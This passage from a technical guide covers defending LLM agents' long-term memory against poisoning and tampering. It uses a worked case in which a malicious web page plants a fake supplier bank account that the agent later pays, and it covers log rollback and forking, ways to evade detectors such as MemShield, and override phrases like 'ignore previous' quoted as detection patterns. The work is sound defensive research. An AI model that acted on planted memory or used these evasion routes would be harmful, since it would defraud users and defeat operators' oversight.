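Excluding MEMORY.md leaves the agent's learned facts unprotected, but including it trains the user to click "accept". A keyed tag suits a file like this better if the harness renews the tag whenever it makes an authorised write, so that only outside changes cause an alarm. *agent context guard* already applies HMAC to Markdown files, though the harness would have to handle renewal at each write. For files with mixed content, agconf divides AGENTS.md into a centrally managed block, which nobody should edit by hand, and a block that each project may change freely.

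The tools have weaknesses because they run on the same machine as the agent. ClawVitals stores its baseline inside the OpenClaw workspace in a file that only the user's account can read. An agent normally runs under that account, so malicious code that rewrites SOUL.md can usually rewrite the stored hash as well. *Soul Guardian* recommends scheduling its check by adding an instruction to HEARTBEAT.md, but when that file changes, it only sends an alert. An attacker who deletes the instruction also stops the scheduled check that would have sent the alert. By default, *workspace integrity guardian* runs once a week, so a change can go undetected for up to seven days.

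A baseline also covers only the files on its list. The hostile AGENTS.md that Forever Security found was a separate file on the customer's computer, and a new file in the Downloads folder would not change the hash of any approved file in the agent's workspace.

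## Detecting deleted, reordered and restored old records

Keyed tags cannot reveal that a record is missing. If the contractor deletes R1 together with its tag, R2, R3 and R4 still verify. He can also restore an old version of a record. Suppose the operator lowers the limit in R1 from $10,000 to $5,000. The contractor copies the earlier row and its tag from a backup and writes them over the new ones. The old limit passes the check because the harness computed that tag.

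A replay restores one old record, and a rollback returns the whole store to an earlier state. To detect either, the harness needs evidence of what the store should contain now.

### Numbering the writes

The harness can number its writes and include the number in each tag. R1 to R4 get the numbers 1 to 4, and the lowered limit, which replaces the old R1, gets 5. The store then holds 5, 2, 3 and 4. After the replay it holds 1, 2, 3 and 4, which has no gaps. Gaps are also a poor warning sign, since ordinary edits and deletions create them.

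The numbers are more useful in a separate append-only log with one entry for each write, edit and deletion, where a gap means that someone has removed an entry. Cutting entries off the end leaves no gap, so the reader also has to know the latest number from another source. Even that check fails if the contractor cuts the log back to entry 4 and the harness then saves something else as entry 5, because the latest number is then correct again even though the lower limit is gone.

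### Hash chains

A hash chain ties each entry to everything before it. Starting from a fixed value h(0), the harness computes

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ record i)

for each new entry, where H is SHA-256 as before. The table shows the chain for the first four records and for three altered versions, with invented hash values cut to two characters.

| Position | Original | R2 edited | R2 deleted | R2 and R3 swapped |
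|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1: 3f | R1: 3f | R1: 3f | R1: 3f |
| 2 | R2: a9 | R2: 52 | R3: 6d | R3: 6d |
| 3 | R3: 07 | R3: e4 | R4: 90 | R2: 1b |
| 4 | R4: c1 | R4: 8b | none | R4: f5 |

Editing R2 changes h(2), which is part of the input to h(3), and so on to the end, so the values for R3 and R4 change even though nobody touched those records. Order matters in memory because the agent normally uses the newest version of a record. Swapping two versions of Ben's delivery note, for example, could send his orders to an old address.

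The formula contains no secret, so a contractor who can write to the log can edit a record and recompute the whole chain. But he cannot make the new chain end in c1, so a reader who kept that value can recompute the chain and see that the last value differs.

Extending a hash chain takes little computation. In the system from Louck's *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), each new log entry requires one hash. Checking a single old entry takes much more, because the reader has to work through the chain from that entry to the end. Crosby and Wallach calculated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that proving one randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million would take 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB.

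### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree shortens the proof by hashing entries in pairs. Saidi notes that such logs are older than agent memory. *MemLineage* takes its format from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that lets website owners spot certificates issued in their name without permission. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) sets out the current rules, which replaced the earlier standard RFC 6962.

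Suppose the purchasing assistant's log has grown to eight entries.

| Entry | Event |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | The harness saves R1 to R4 |
| 5 | The operator lowers the limit in R1 to $5,000 |
| 6 | Ben changes the warehouse in R4 from Leeds to York |
| 7 | Ana changes R2 to group her invoices by supplier |
| 8 | Ana deletes R3 |

The harness builds the tree in three steps.

1. It puts a zero byte in front of each entry and hashes the result, which gives L1 = H(0 ‖ entry 1) and so on up to L8.
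2. It joins neighbouring hashes, puts a one byte in front and hashes again, so that N12 = H(1 ‖ L1 ‖ L2).
3. It repeats step 2 on the results until a single value, the root, is left.

```
                    root
               /            \
          N1234              N5678
         /     \            /     \
      N12       N34      N56       N78
      / \       / \      / \       / \
    L1   L2   L3   L4  L5   L6   L7   L8
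```

The zero and one bytes stop an attacker from presenting two joined hashes as a log entry. When the number of entries is not a power of two, the left branch holds the largest power of two below the total.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log with a given root. To check entry 5, the reader needs the entry, the root, and three hashes from the server: L6, N78 and N1234. The reader computes L5 from the entry and then

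N56 = H(1 ‖ L5 ‖ L6)
N5678 = H(1 ‖ N56 ‖ N78)
root = H(1 ‖ N1234 ‖ N5678)

and compares the result with the root. The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, and eight entries make three levels. A million entries make twenty, since 2^20 is 1,048,576, so the proof takes 640 bytes with SHA-256. For the log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned a proof of about 3 KB. *MemMark* (2026), a watermarking system for agent memory, stores the proof with each logged decision, so an auditor who recovers only part of a log can still check the surviving pieces.

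A consistency proof shows that a longer log begins with the same entries as a shorter one. Suppose the reader kept the root from when the log had six entries, and the server now presents a root for eight. The server supplies N1234, N56 and N78. The reader checks that

old root = H(1 ‖ N1234 ‖ N56)
new root = H(1 ‖ N1234 ‖ H(1 ‖ N56 ‖ N78))

The same two hashes, N1234 and N56, stand for the first six entries in both lines. If both lines hold, nobody has changed, removed or reordered any of those entries. If the contractor had rebuilt the tree without entry 5, he could not supply hashes that satisfy both lines. For n entries, the proof needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 21 for a million entries.

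### Where to keep the latest root

These checks can fail if the reader's copy of the root is out of date. Suppose the contractor restores the entire memory server, including the log, tags and root, to its state after entry 4. The log, tags and root still match each other. Signing the root does not help, because the old root's signature is also valid. To detect the rollback, the reader needs a newer root or counter stored outside the server.

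The root has to be kept in a place that an attacker on the memory server cannot write to, such as a small service under a separate account. That service could reject any new root without a consistency proof from the previous one. In *Opal* (2026), a private memory system for personal assistants, each request carries the current value of a counter. Code in an enclave, a protected area of the server's processor, computes a keyed tag from the counter and the roots of the stored data. Old data come with an old counter value, so the enclave rejects them.

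Entries written since the last outside copy remain exposed. If the harness copies the root out every midnight, an attacker can remove that day's writes at 11 p.m. *MemLineage* anchors its root when the host program starts and then makes a checkpoint after every N entries, so a larger N leaves more entries exposed. System-scoped rules such as R1 rarely change, so the harness can copy the root out after every write to them with little overhead. An attacker who takes over the harness can sign false entries from then on, but the roots already held elsewhere still protect earlier entries.

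### Two readers with different roots

An attacker who controls the log and its signing key can keep two versions of the log. Ana's and Ben's sessions might run on separate copies of the harness. The server sends Ana's harness a log with entry 5 and Ben's a log without it, then extends the two logs separately. As a result, Ana needs a second approver above $5,000, while Ben needs one only above $10,000. Each harness receives valid inclusion proofs, and each new root is consistent with the last one it received. Neither harness can detect the fork alone, but if they compare roots, they will find that no consistency proof connects them.

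Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log's operator can evade their checks in this way. They mention gossip, in which clients compare signed roots, but leave its design to others. Crosby and Wallach require clients to send each new root to auditors immediately, and at least one auditor must be honest. The operator can instead publish the roots where everyone sees the same ones, such as in a newspaper. A company with two harnesses has an easier job because both can read the latest root from the same outside service.

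Tampering is detected only if someone compares the roots. Crosby and Wallach point out that a dishonest log operator who knows nobody will check a particular root can tamper with the entries it covers. Auditors can save work by checking a random sample, and an operator who tampers regularly is then very unlikely to go undetected for long.

### Deletions and authorised restores

A log that never loses entries needs a way to record deletions. When Ana learns that the account number in R3 is wrong and deletes the record, the harness appends a tombstone (entry 8), a signed entry that names R3 and gives the reason for the deletion. The harness removes R3 from the store, but entry 3 stays in the log as evidence that R3 existed. *MemLineage* logs only a hash of each record's identifier and signature, so the log does not contain the deleted text, but a legal duty to erase data may require more than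 this. *VCT* (2026), a system for verifiable chat transcripts, also marks deletions, by replacing a deleted conversation's hash with one that records the deletion.

A tombstone works only if the harness checks for it. Before a record reaches the prompt, *MemLineage* checks the signature and the inclusion proof and looks up a trust label, but its published steps do not include checking for a tombstone. If the contractor copied the deleted record R3 back into the store, its signature and inclusion proof would both still be valid. The trust label might still stop a payment based on a web page, but it would not block a restored record that originally came from a trusted source.

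Operators also have good reasons to restore old data. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025), a design for cloud applications, treats an authorised restore as a new event, so the restored contents get a new root and the next counter value. A covert rollback, even by an insider, fails the check because it reuses the old root, but an insider can still misuse the restore function.

Restoring the memory store does not undo the agent's actions outside it. If Ana approved a single payment and the agent has already made it, a restore can mark the approval as unused again, and the agent may pay twice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agents, warns of such duplicated actions and revived permissions. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers have any rollback mechanism, so researchers have done little work on how to restore an agent safely.

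### Being in the log, being current and being found

The $10,000 version of R1 is entry 1 of the log, so it will always have a valid inclusion proof. The harness also has to check whether that version is current and whether a search for the payment rules returned all of them, and each check needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This record is in the log | Inclusion proof against a root held outside the server | The record may be outdated or deleted |
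| The store matches the log | Replay of the whole log, or a tree over the current records | A search may leave records out |
| A search by field returned every match | Merkle aggregation | A record with the wrong field value stays hidden |
| A similarity search followed its stated procedure | Repetition of the search, or a zero-knowledge proof | Relevant records may be missing from the results |

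For a store this small, the harness can replay the log. After eight entries, the store should contain R1 with the $5,000 limit, R2 with grouping by supplier, R4 with York, and no R3. Any difference is an error or an attack. Replaying millions of entries before every session would be impractical, so a larger system can keep a second Merkle tree over the current records, sorted by identifier, and hold its root outside the server as well. Because the tree is sorted, proofs that R2 and R4 are neighbours also show that R3 is absent. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in a separate paper on authenticated dictionaries, develop structures for proving whether an item is in a changing set on an untrusted server. Someone still has to replay the log from time to time to confirm that the second tree follows from it.

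With Merkle aggregation, which Crosby and Wallach introduced in their work on logs, a server can prove that a search by field returned every match. Each leaf carries a flag, for example "system-scoped". A parent's flag is set if either child's is, and the hashes cover the flags. In the eight-entry log, the flag is set on entries 1 and 5. When asked for all system-scoped entries, the server returns those two, plus the hash and flag of each branch it leaves out: L2, N34, L6 and N78. The reader recomputes the root and checks that the flag is off on every omitted branch. If the server hid entry 5 by switching off its flag, the root would no longer match. The harness now has every version of R1 and can take the latest. Tombstones for system-scoped records need the flag too, or a deleted rule would still appear to be in force.

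The flag must be correct when the entry is added, so a search will miss a payment rule filed under Ana's name. Nodes can also hold values other than flags. If each node holds the largest payment below it, an auditor can ask for every payment above a given amount. The same information lets an operator shrink an old log and prove that every purged entry was of a kind the auditors had agreed to discard. In Crosby and Wallach's test, a log that kept 1.92% of its events shrank to 2.29% of its original size. Auditors must finish any checks involving the purged entries before the purge, because the server cannot produce those proofs afterwards.

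Similarity search is harder to verify. *V3DB* (2026) is about whether a service can prove that its results are exactly what a published search procedure returns on a fixed snapshot of the data. Many vector databases link each embedding to some of its neighbours and answer a query by following these links towards the closest match. *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first describes a simple way to check this kind of search. The data's owner puts every embedding and its links into a Merkle tree and signs the root. For each query, the server sends all the embeddings it visited, with their proofs, and the client repeats the search. With embeddings of 3,072 numbers each, the proof came to 77.61 MB, of which 93.1% was the embeddings. The paper's own scheme replaces the embeddings with short cryptographic commitments.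 *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the client check the results without revealing the index. The proof took 16.5 KB for a collection of a million vectors.

Both systems prove that the server ran the search correctly on a particular index. The search is approximate, so it can miss the closest record even when the server is honest. Avramov and colleagues report settings in which the proven search found the closest record more than 90% of the time on every test collection. They do not try to prove that the index is well built. A dishonest provider could publish an index with no links to R1, and the proof for each search that missed R1 would still be valid. In Zhou and colleagues' system, the data's owner builds the index, and the security argument assumes that the owner is honest.

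Even an exact search might not return R1, because Ana's request to pay Northgate could be more similar to a dozen notes about Northgate than to a general rule about approvals. The harness should therefore fetch system-scoped rules by their scope field and use similarity search only for material the agent can do without.

None of this evidence shows that a record is true, and neither does a valid tag. Certificate Transparency has the same limit. Laurie and colleagues state that the logs do not themselves detect wrongly issued certificates and rely on domain owners and other interested parties to look for them.

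## Logging every write and using the log to undo damage

Once Ana discovers that R3 contains a criminal's account number, the operator has to find out how the number got into memory and where it has gone since. Both depend on what the harness logged at the time.

### The write event

A write event is a log entry that describes one change to one record. The log should be tamper-evident, for example through a hash chain. The table shows the event for R3, with invented values.

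| Field | Value for R3 | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Record and version | R3, version 1 | Distinguishes this text from later edits |
| Operation | Create | Separates new records from edits, deletions and restores |
| Old content hash | None | Identifies the text that the write replaced |
| New content hash | 5c…e1 | Links the event to the text in the store |
| Principal | Agent, working for Ana | Identifies the writer |
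| Session | 2093 | Leads to the conversation |
| Scope | Ana | Shows whose sessions could load the record |
| Origin | Web page | Shows how far to trust the content |
| Source reference | Browser call 6, with a saved copy of the page | Shows what the agent read |
| Model and tool call | Model name and version, memory call 7 | Finds other writes by a faulty model |
| Time | 5 October 2026, 14:12 UTC | Puts events in order |
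| Decision | Accepted under write policy 12, no reviewer | Shows which rule let the record in |

The source reference needs a saved copy of the page because the page can change. When a program makes a record from other records, the source reference lists those records and their versions. The log also includes an event for each refused write, with the reason for the refusal.

trackr.live's *Agent Memory Poisoning Survives the Session*, an article for security teams, proposes a shorter minimum: the record's identifier, the session and user, a content hash, and the provenance with a trust level. That would be enough to trace R3 to a web page, but not to show what an edit replaced or which rule admitted it. The article sorts provenance into user input, tool output, retrieved documents and the agent's own inferences, and it warns that the last label is easy to misuse. Labelling R3 as an inference,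 for example, would hide its web origin.

### Who fills in the fields

The model should supply only the text and, for an edit, the record to change. The harness fills in the rest from events it handled directly. It can link session 2093 to Ana because she logged in, and it can record that a web page was involved because it carried out the browser call.

The model's own account of its source is not evidence. Its output might include the words "Ana confirmed this account by phone", but the model generated those words from a prompt that already contained the criminal's page, and the page may have dictated them. Lin and colleagues express the requirement as a condition on every record m in the store:

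src(m) ≠ ⊥ and auth_W(src(m), m, t_w(m)) = 1

Here src(m) is the principal behind the record, ⊥ means that no principal is known, and t_w(m) is the time of the write. auth_W returns 1 only if the harness has authenticated the source, tied it to this write, and found the write permitted under the policy in force at that time. Lin and colleagues explicitly rule out a self-reported approval flag as a substitute.

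If the prompt contained Ana's message and two web pages, the harness cannot determine which of the three the new sentence came from. The cautious solution is to list all three as sources and label the record with the least trusted origin among them.

Hosted services do not always let the application set these fields. Until June 2026, a model on AWS's AgentCore inferred all metadata values while extracting memories, so the wording of a web page could have influenced the label meant to warn about it. Applications can now attach a value that reaches the long-term record unchanged, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports strictly consistent metadata for long-term memory* (2026). Classmethod's *[Update] Tried Using Strictly Consistent Metadata with AgentCore Memory Long-Term Memory* reports a limit of three such text keys and adds that the service does not merge records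 whose values differ. Origin is therefore a good use for one key, since it would keep web content separate from what users said, but a unique event number would probably stop the service from merging anything.

### From proposal to commit

A write then goes through six steps.

1. The model's output asks to save a sentence. The harness treats this as a proposal and changes nothing yet.
2. The harness adds the principal, session, scope, origin and source reference.
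3. Ordinary code checks whether this principal may write to this scope. Ana's session, for example, may not edit R1.
4. For an edit, the harness checks that the record still has the hash it had when the model read it. If another session has changed the record in the meantime, the harness fetches the new version and starts again.
5. The write policy accepts the proposal, refuses it, or holds it for a person to review.
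6. The harness saves the record, its tag and the write event in a single database transaction, so that none of them can exist without the others.

If the log and the store are separate systems, no single transaction covers both. The harness can instead log each intended write before making it and log a confirmation afterward. If the confirmation is missing, someone needs to check the record.

*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026), a proposed common format for memory operations across different products, turns step 5 into a review queue. A held write stays invisible to searches until a reviewer approves it. The reviewer sees a comparison of the proposed write and the current state, and the reply records the reviewer's identity, the time and optionally a reason. For R3, the reviewer would see a new bank account taken from a web page and could phone Northgate before approving it.

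Some of the format's defaults rely too much on the caller. The caller requests review by setting a flag, which is off by default. The operator can also define rules that force a review, and should, because a model misled by a web page is unlikely to request one. The format also gives each memory a confidence of 1.0 unless the caller sets another value, so R3 would enter the store as certain. An optional feature automatically approves a type of write after the reviewer has made the same decision several times. This saves work, but an attacker could submit harmless writes of that type until approval becomes automatic, then submit a harmful one.

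There are too many writes for people to review them all. In trackr.live's illustrative calculation, 4,000 daily users who each generate 6 to 12 writes produce 24,000 to 48,000 writes a day. In the purchasing assistant, reviewing system-scoped rules and new or changed bank details would be worth the delay.

### Writes that the harness can miss

A harness that logs only the memory calls in a conversation will miss changes that come from elsewhere.

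Summarization and consolidation often run in the background. In AgentCore, a model compares new information with similar records and chooses whether to add a record, update one or do nothing, according to HKU SPACE's *Building smarter AI agents*, a repost of an AWS article. For extraction, the stage that turns conversations into memories, AWS's *AgentCore generate memory observability data* lists log fields for the actor, the session and the original event. For consolidation, it lists the session but not the actor or the original event, so an investigator could be unable to trace information back past the point where two records were merged.

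Expiry is also a write, so the harness should log each expiry as a deletion, with the expiry policy as the principal. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* describes a setting that deletes memories automatically after a set time. This is fine for old delivery notes, but if it applied to R1, it would delete the approval rule without anyone having decided to drop it. The harness should therefore exempt system-scoped rules from expiry.

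Imported memories can lack a stored source to go back to. AgentCore normally builds long-term memories from short-term events, which AWS describes as immutable, timestamped and associated with a specific actor and session. In September 2026, AWS added a function that accepts content for long-term memory without storing such an event (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports direct ingestion to long-term memory*, 2026). A company that uses this function should keep its own copy of what it submits.

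Administrators can edit memory through a web console or an API. Anthropic's hosted memory stores log these edits alongside the agent's own, and Anthropic's *Memory Versions* lists four kinds of author: a user, an API key, a service account and a session. If three programs share one API key, the log cannot show which program made an edit. A session entry identifies only the session, so an investigator has to look up who started it.

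Files are the hardest to audit because any text editor can change them. On Anthropic's platform, the agent edits its memories with ordinary file tools, and the service saves each write as a new version. The harness can hash files on a user's own disk at the start and end of each session and log any unexplained change as made by an unknown principal.

A caller may also be able to switch off the history. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* documents an option that does this for a single request, so a compromised program could change a record without leaving a revision. The harness should block that option. Comparing the store each night with the last logged hash of each record will catch most changes the harness missed, but not those reversed before the next comparison.

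### Logging reads

The write log shows how R3 entered the store but not which sessions relied on it. To trace those sessions, the harness needs to log a read event each time it builds a prompt, with the session, time, query, and the identifier and version of every record it included. Logging only the search results is not enough, because the harness may drop some of them before building the prompt.

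A product's standard monitoring may not provide this. For each retrieval, the AgentCore documentation lists the memory resource, the namespace (the partition searched) and any errors, but not the records returned. An investigator could learn that Ana's partition had been searched, but not whether the search returned R3. Anthropic's service makes this easier, because the agent reads memory through file tools and each tool call and result appears in the session's event stream. Munirathinam's format also logs every read, mainly so that an operator can detect someone extracting large amounts of data.

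A read event proves only that R3 was in a prompt, not that it affected the answer, so the investigator also needs the tool calls that followed. A payment call containing 4471 is much stronger evidence of an effect than the read alone.

Logs also have to be kept for longer than the delay between a bad write and its effect. In an example from trackr.live, an attacker plants a record on day 0 that first causes harm on day 45, when a company with a typical retention policy has already deleted the write event. Keeping every text for months creates a privacy problem, so the article suggests keeping identifiers, provenance and hashes for longer than the text. But a plain hash protects short text poorly. The account number in R3 has four digits, so anyone who knew the rest of the sentence could recover the number from the hash in at most 10,000 tries. A keyed tag avoids this. A company that keeps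 only hashes or tags cannot restore the old text from its log.

### Investigating R3

Suppose that on 28 October Northgate complains about an unpaid invoice. By then the store also holds R5, a list of supplier accounts that a nightly job compiles from Ana's other records. The operator immediately quarantines R3 and blocks payments to account 4471, then investigates.

1. **Find the source.** R3's write event leads to session 2093 and the saved copy of the page. The copy contains the number 4471, so the agent summarised the page correctly and the page was false. The site's address differs from Northgate's by one letter. A search of the log finds no other record from that site.
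2. **List the later uses.** The read log shows R3 in the prompts of two sessions. In the first, Ana asked which suppliers offer discounts, and no tool call followed. In the second, on 26 October, the agent paid $4,200 to account 4471.
3. **List the derived records.** The nightly job used R3 when it wrote version 2 of R5. The investigator looks up the uses of that version too, then searches for anything made from it, and repeats this until nothing new turns up. Anything that the agent saved in a session with R3 or R5 in its prompt also needs checking.
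4. **Quarantine them.** The harness excludes version 2 of R5 from every search and prompt but keeps the text as evidence.
5. **Restore a prior version.** Version 1 of R5 lists only another supplier, Halden Print. The harness saves that text again as version 3, with a new tag and a write event that names the investigator. R3 has no earlier version, so it stays in quarantine, and Ana enters the account number from the signed contract as a new record.
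6. **Check the actions already taken.** The company asks its bank to recall the $4,200. It also searches emails, shared files and scheduled payments for 4471, since the agent could read the number there and save it again.

The saved source matters in step 1 because a true document can also produce a bad record. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a supplier's PDF with payment instructions that are valid only until 30 June. The agent stores the payment details without the date, and in July it pays an obsolete account. Comparing the record with the PDF would show that the date was missing.

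Step 3 can matter more than removing the original record. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents learned new skills from earlier ones. Removing the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance, and removing all their descendants as well recovered more, but not all of it.

Listing every visible source as a dependency can make this step far too broad, though. Lin and colleagues also report on LinEra, a system that keeps such lists and erases everything derived from a deleted source. In a test on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had worked through four turns at a time. A company that wants to be able to repair its agent's memory should therefore have the summariser work on a few turns at a time.

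Agents often fail when asked to clean up their own memory. Chen and colleagues tested this on 310 cases with two harnesses, four memory systems and three models. After a malicious memory had reached the store, they gave the agent the same neutral repair prompt in every case. The agents repaired 56.1% of the poisoned cases, meaning that the malicious content was gone or harmless and every required benign memory had survived. Chen and colleagues checked this in the store itself and did not rely on the agent's claims. The agents had no list of affected records. A person working from a log should do better, but the benchmark did not test that. Munirathinam reports that provenance was the strongest aid in recovering a poisoned store, although the result comes from his own format on his own benchmark.

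An operator should also check in advance that the memory product can delete a single record. According to Munirathinam, outside software cannot delete individual records from Cognee, an open-source memory framework, because its public function for adding data does not expose their internal identifiers.

### Restoring a whole snapshot

The operator could skip most of these steps by restoring a snapshot of the store from 4 October, the day before the agent saved R3. The table shows what would happen to everything saved since then.

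| Date | Event | After the restore |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October | The agent saves R3 | R3 is gone, as intended |
| 6 October | Ben saves R4 with the Leeds warehouse | R4 is gone |
| 8 October | The operator lowers the limit in R1 to $5,000 | The limit is $10,000 again |
| 12 October | Ben changes R4 to York | R4 is gone |
| 15 October | The nightly job adds Northgate to R5 | Northgate is gone, as intended |
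| 20 October | Ana changes R2 to group invoices by supplier | R2 groups them by project again |
| 22 October | Ana deletes an old note with a courier's home address | The address is back |
| 26 October | The agent pays $4,200 to account 4471 | The payment stands |

The restore would remove two bad changes and undo five legitimate ones. The courier's address could also put the company in breach of a legal duty to erase it. Lin and colleagues therefore require a rollback from time t to an earlier time t₀ to satisfy

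L(rollback(M_t, t₀)) = P_t(L(M_t₀))

where M is the state of memory, L picks out the live memory that the agent uses, and P_t applies the deletions and access rules in force now. The address would then stay deleted. The rule also leaves the audit log alone, so the evidence about R3 would survive the restore.

The formula does not bring back the $5,000 limit or Ben's warehouse. The operator can recover those by starting from the snapshot and replaying the log without R3 or anything derived from it. Replaying edits by Ana, Ben and the operator is simple if the log kept their text. Summaries are harder because a model rerun on slightly different records may word them differently. A snapshot is still the better starting point if the log is incomplete, or if an attacker had direct access to the database for an unknown period.

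### Version histories in three products

Three large providers document what their hosted memory services keep after a change.

| | AWS AgentCore Memory | Google Memory Bank | Anthropic memory stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept after an update | Old record, marked invalid by consolidation | New revision, plus the text extracted before merging | New version |
| Author or source | Metadata that the application attaches | Labels that the caller attaches | User, API key, service account or session |
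| Retention | Append-only trail, plus any change notices that the customer stores | 365 days by default | 30 days, longer for recent versions of existing memories |
| After deletion | Notice with identifiers only | Up to 48 hours | Until the version's retention ends |
| Way back | Save the old text again | One rollback call per memory | Save the old text again |

It is unclear how much of AgentCore's history a customer can read. AWS describes the history of invalidated records as fully recoverable. But AWS's *Memory record streaming* says that consolidation also triggers a deletion notice containing only identifiers, and the record format in AWS's *MemoryRecord* has no field for a status, version or source event. The reposted AWS article says that the service marks memories invalid "instead of instantly deleting them", so it may delete them later.

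AgentCore customers can keep their own log of changes to long-term memory. Since March 2026, AgentCore has been able to send a notice of each change to a data stream in the customer's account, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory announces streaming notifications for long-term memory* (2026) suggests auditing as one use. A customer that chooses the full-content setting and stores the notices will already have a record's text when the deletion notice arrives. The notices have no separate field for the user or session, so the application has to put these in the metadata. Delivery can fail, for example because of a missing permission, so the customer should monitor the failure count and compare its copy with the live records.

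If R5 contained a wrong number, the investigator could use Google's extracted text to check whether the number was already wrong when the service extracted it from the source or became wrong during merging. Deletion is the weak point, because if an attacker got the agent to delete R1 at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the investigator could no longer access the revisions on Monday morning.

Anthropic's service offers the most direct way to trace a bad record to its source. Each version that an agent writes identifies a session, and that session's transcript, which persists until the customer deletes it, contains the browser call and its result. To handle leaked secrets and deletion requests, the customer can redact an old version, which erases its text and hash but keeps the author and time. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, older versions may disappear after 30 days unless the customer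 exports them. Thirty days would have been long enough for R3, which caused its first payment after three weeks. It would not have been long enough for an attack with a 45-day delay if the agent had used the bad record to write another and deleted the original soon afterwards.

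## Finding suspicious writes

R3 passes every check described so far. To stop it before Ana paid, a program would have had to judge that the write looked wrong. It could base that judgement on the record's text or on the metadata already in the write log, namely the writer, time and session. An attacker chooses the text freely but has less control over the metadata, because the harness fills it in.

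### Records that arrive together

A single planted record may lose to genuine ones in a search, so an attacker may plant several copies of the same claim. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, look for the traces this leaves. Their detector runs when the harness retrieves records, and it treats the k records returned for a query as one batch. It computes three numbers between 0 and 1:

- time burst = pairs of records written within a set interval of each other ÷ all pairs
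- writer overlap = 1 − (number of different writers ÷ number of records)
- context overlap = records sharing the most common context tag, such as a session ÷ number of records

In one example, someone asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich, and the search returns four records. Three are planted, all from one writer in one session, two seconds apart. The fourth is an old definition by another writer. Three of the six pairs of records are close in time (0.50), two writers account for four records (0.50), and three of the four records share a session (0.75). A logistic formula turns the weighted sum of these numbers into a score of 0.91. This is above the threshold of 0.78, which is set so that about 95% of clean batches fall below it, so the detector flags the batch without any model reading the text.

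If the score is below the threshold, a second detector runs. An LLM judge reads each record with its metadata and answers whether it is malicious. The detector scores the batch by the highest probability the judge assigns to "yes" for any record, and flags the batch if that score exceeds a second threshold.

Deshmukh and colleagues tested all 48 combinations of four open models, three embedding models and four public datasets. Each combination had 30 clean and 60 poisoned batches.

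| Judge model | Caught by judge alone | Caught by metadata alone | Caught by both together | False alarms, both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31% | 99% | 99% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 99% | 99% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 99% | 99% | 9.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 99% | 99% | 6.4% |

Mistral scored so many clean records near 1.0 that the threshold rose to 1.0, which no record could exceed. The largest model flagged too few records. Metadata alone did as well as metadata and the judge together, so in this test the judge could only add false alarms and cost.

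The 99% figure is somewhat doubtful. The datasets hold questions, documents and code, so the testers presumably assigned the writers, times and sessions themselves, and the planted records had exactly the features that the detector measures. The detector caught 73% when the attacker used a different writer for each record, and 47% when he disguised all three features. It also caught only 73% of batches with two planted records. Deshmukh and colleagues put single planted records, such as R3, out of scope because there is nothing to compare them with.

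Clean batches may look more suspicious in practice than in the test. Suppose Ana saves four preferences in ten minutes on her first day. If a later search returns all four, they share a writer and a session and were written close together, so the batch scores higher than the sandwich attack on every feature. A company would have to set the threshold from its own records. In a store where each user writes alone, writer overlap carries almost no information.

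Deshmukh and colleagues also report 67.8% fewer judge calls than with a judge that reads every record, probably because two thirds of the test batches were poisoned. Their diagram shows clean batches passing without a model call, but their algorithm sends the judge every batch that the metadata check does not flag. The check flagged nearly all the poisoned batches, which alone saves about two thirds of the calls. In ordinary traffic, where almost every batch is clean, the saving would fall to about 5%, the share of clean batches that the check flags by mistake.

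### The bound on false alarms

The judge's threshold comes from a method called split-conformal calibration. The operator runs the judge on N batches known to be clean, records the highest "yes" probability in each, and sets the threshold near the top of those values. If the threshold is the second highest of 30 values, for example, a new clean batch exceeds it only by ranking first or second among 31, and the chance of that is at most 2 in 31, or 6.5%. In general,

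Pr(a clean batch exceeds the threshold) ≤ α + 1/(N + 1)

where α is the false alarm rate that the operator chooses. With α = 0.05 and N = 30, the bound is about 8.2%. It holds for any judge model, even a useless one like Mistral.

The argument assumes that the new batch is exchangeable with the calibration batches, meaning that every ordering of the 31 batches was equally likely. A company that calibrates in March and takes on forty new suppliers in April breaks this assumption. The bound is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular deployment can do worse.

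The 8.2% bound covers only the judge. The metadata check is designed to have a false alarm rate of about 5%, so the combined limit for the whole system is roughly 13%. The measured rate averaged 9.6% and exceeded 10% in 23 of the 48 combinations, yet Deshmukh and Das describe the system in their abstract as within the 8.2% bound. They also count 12 attacks in the abstract but list two in the later slides. Each combination had 30 clean batches, so one false alarm moves its rate by 3.3 points. Deshmukh and colleagues recommend recalibrating with at least 200 clean batches.

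### Scoring the text

R3 did contain a clue, because the criminal's address differed from Northgate's by one letter. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the security firm Forcepoint proposes a risk score for each memory that rises with phrases such as "from now on" and with the sudden appearance of an unfamiliar domain, contact or vendor. The criminal's address would have counted as unfamiliar, but so would every genuine new supplier.

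*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, published in January 2026, tested a more elaborate score against MINJA, the attack that links one patient's identifier to another's in a medical agent's memory. The defence works in four steps.

1. A guard searches the user's message for phrases such as "Knowledge:" or "ignore previous" and can ask an LLM for a second opinion.
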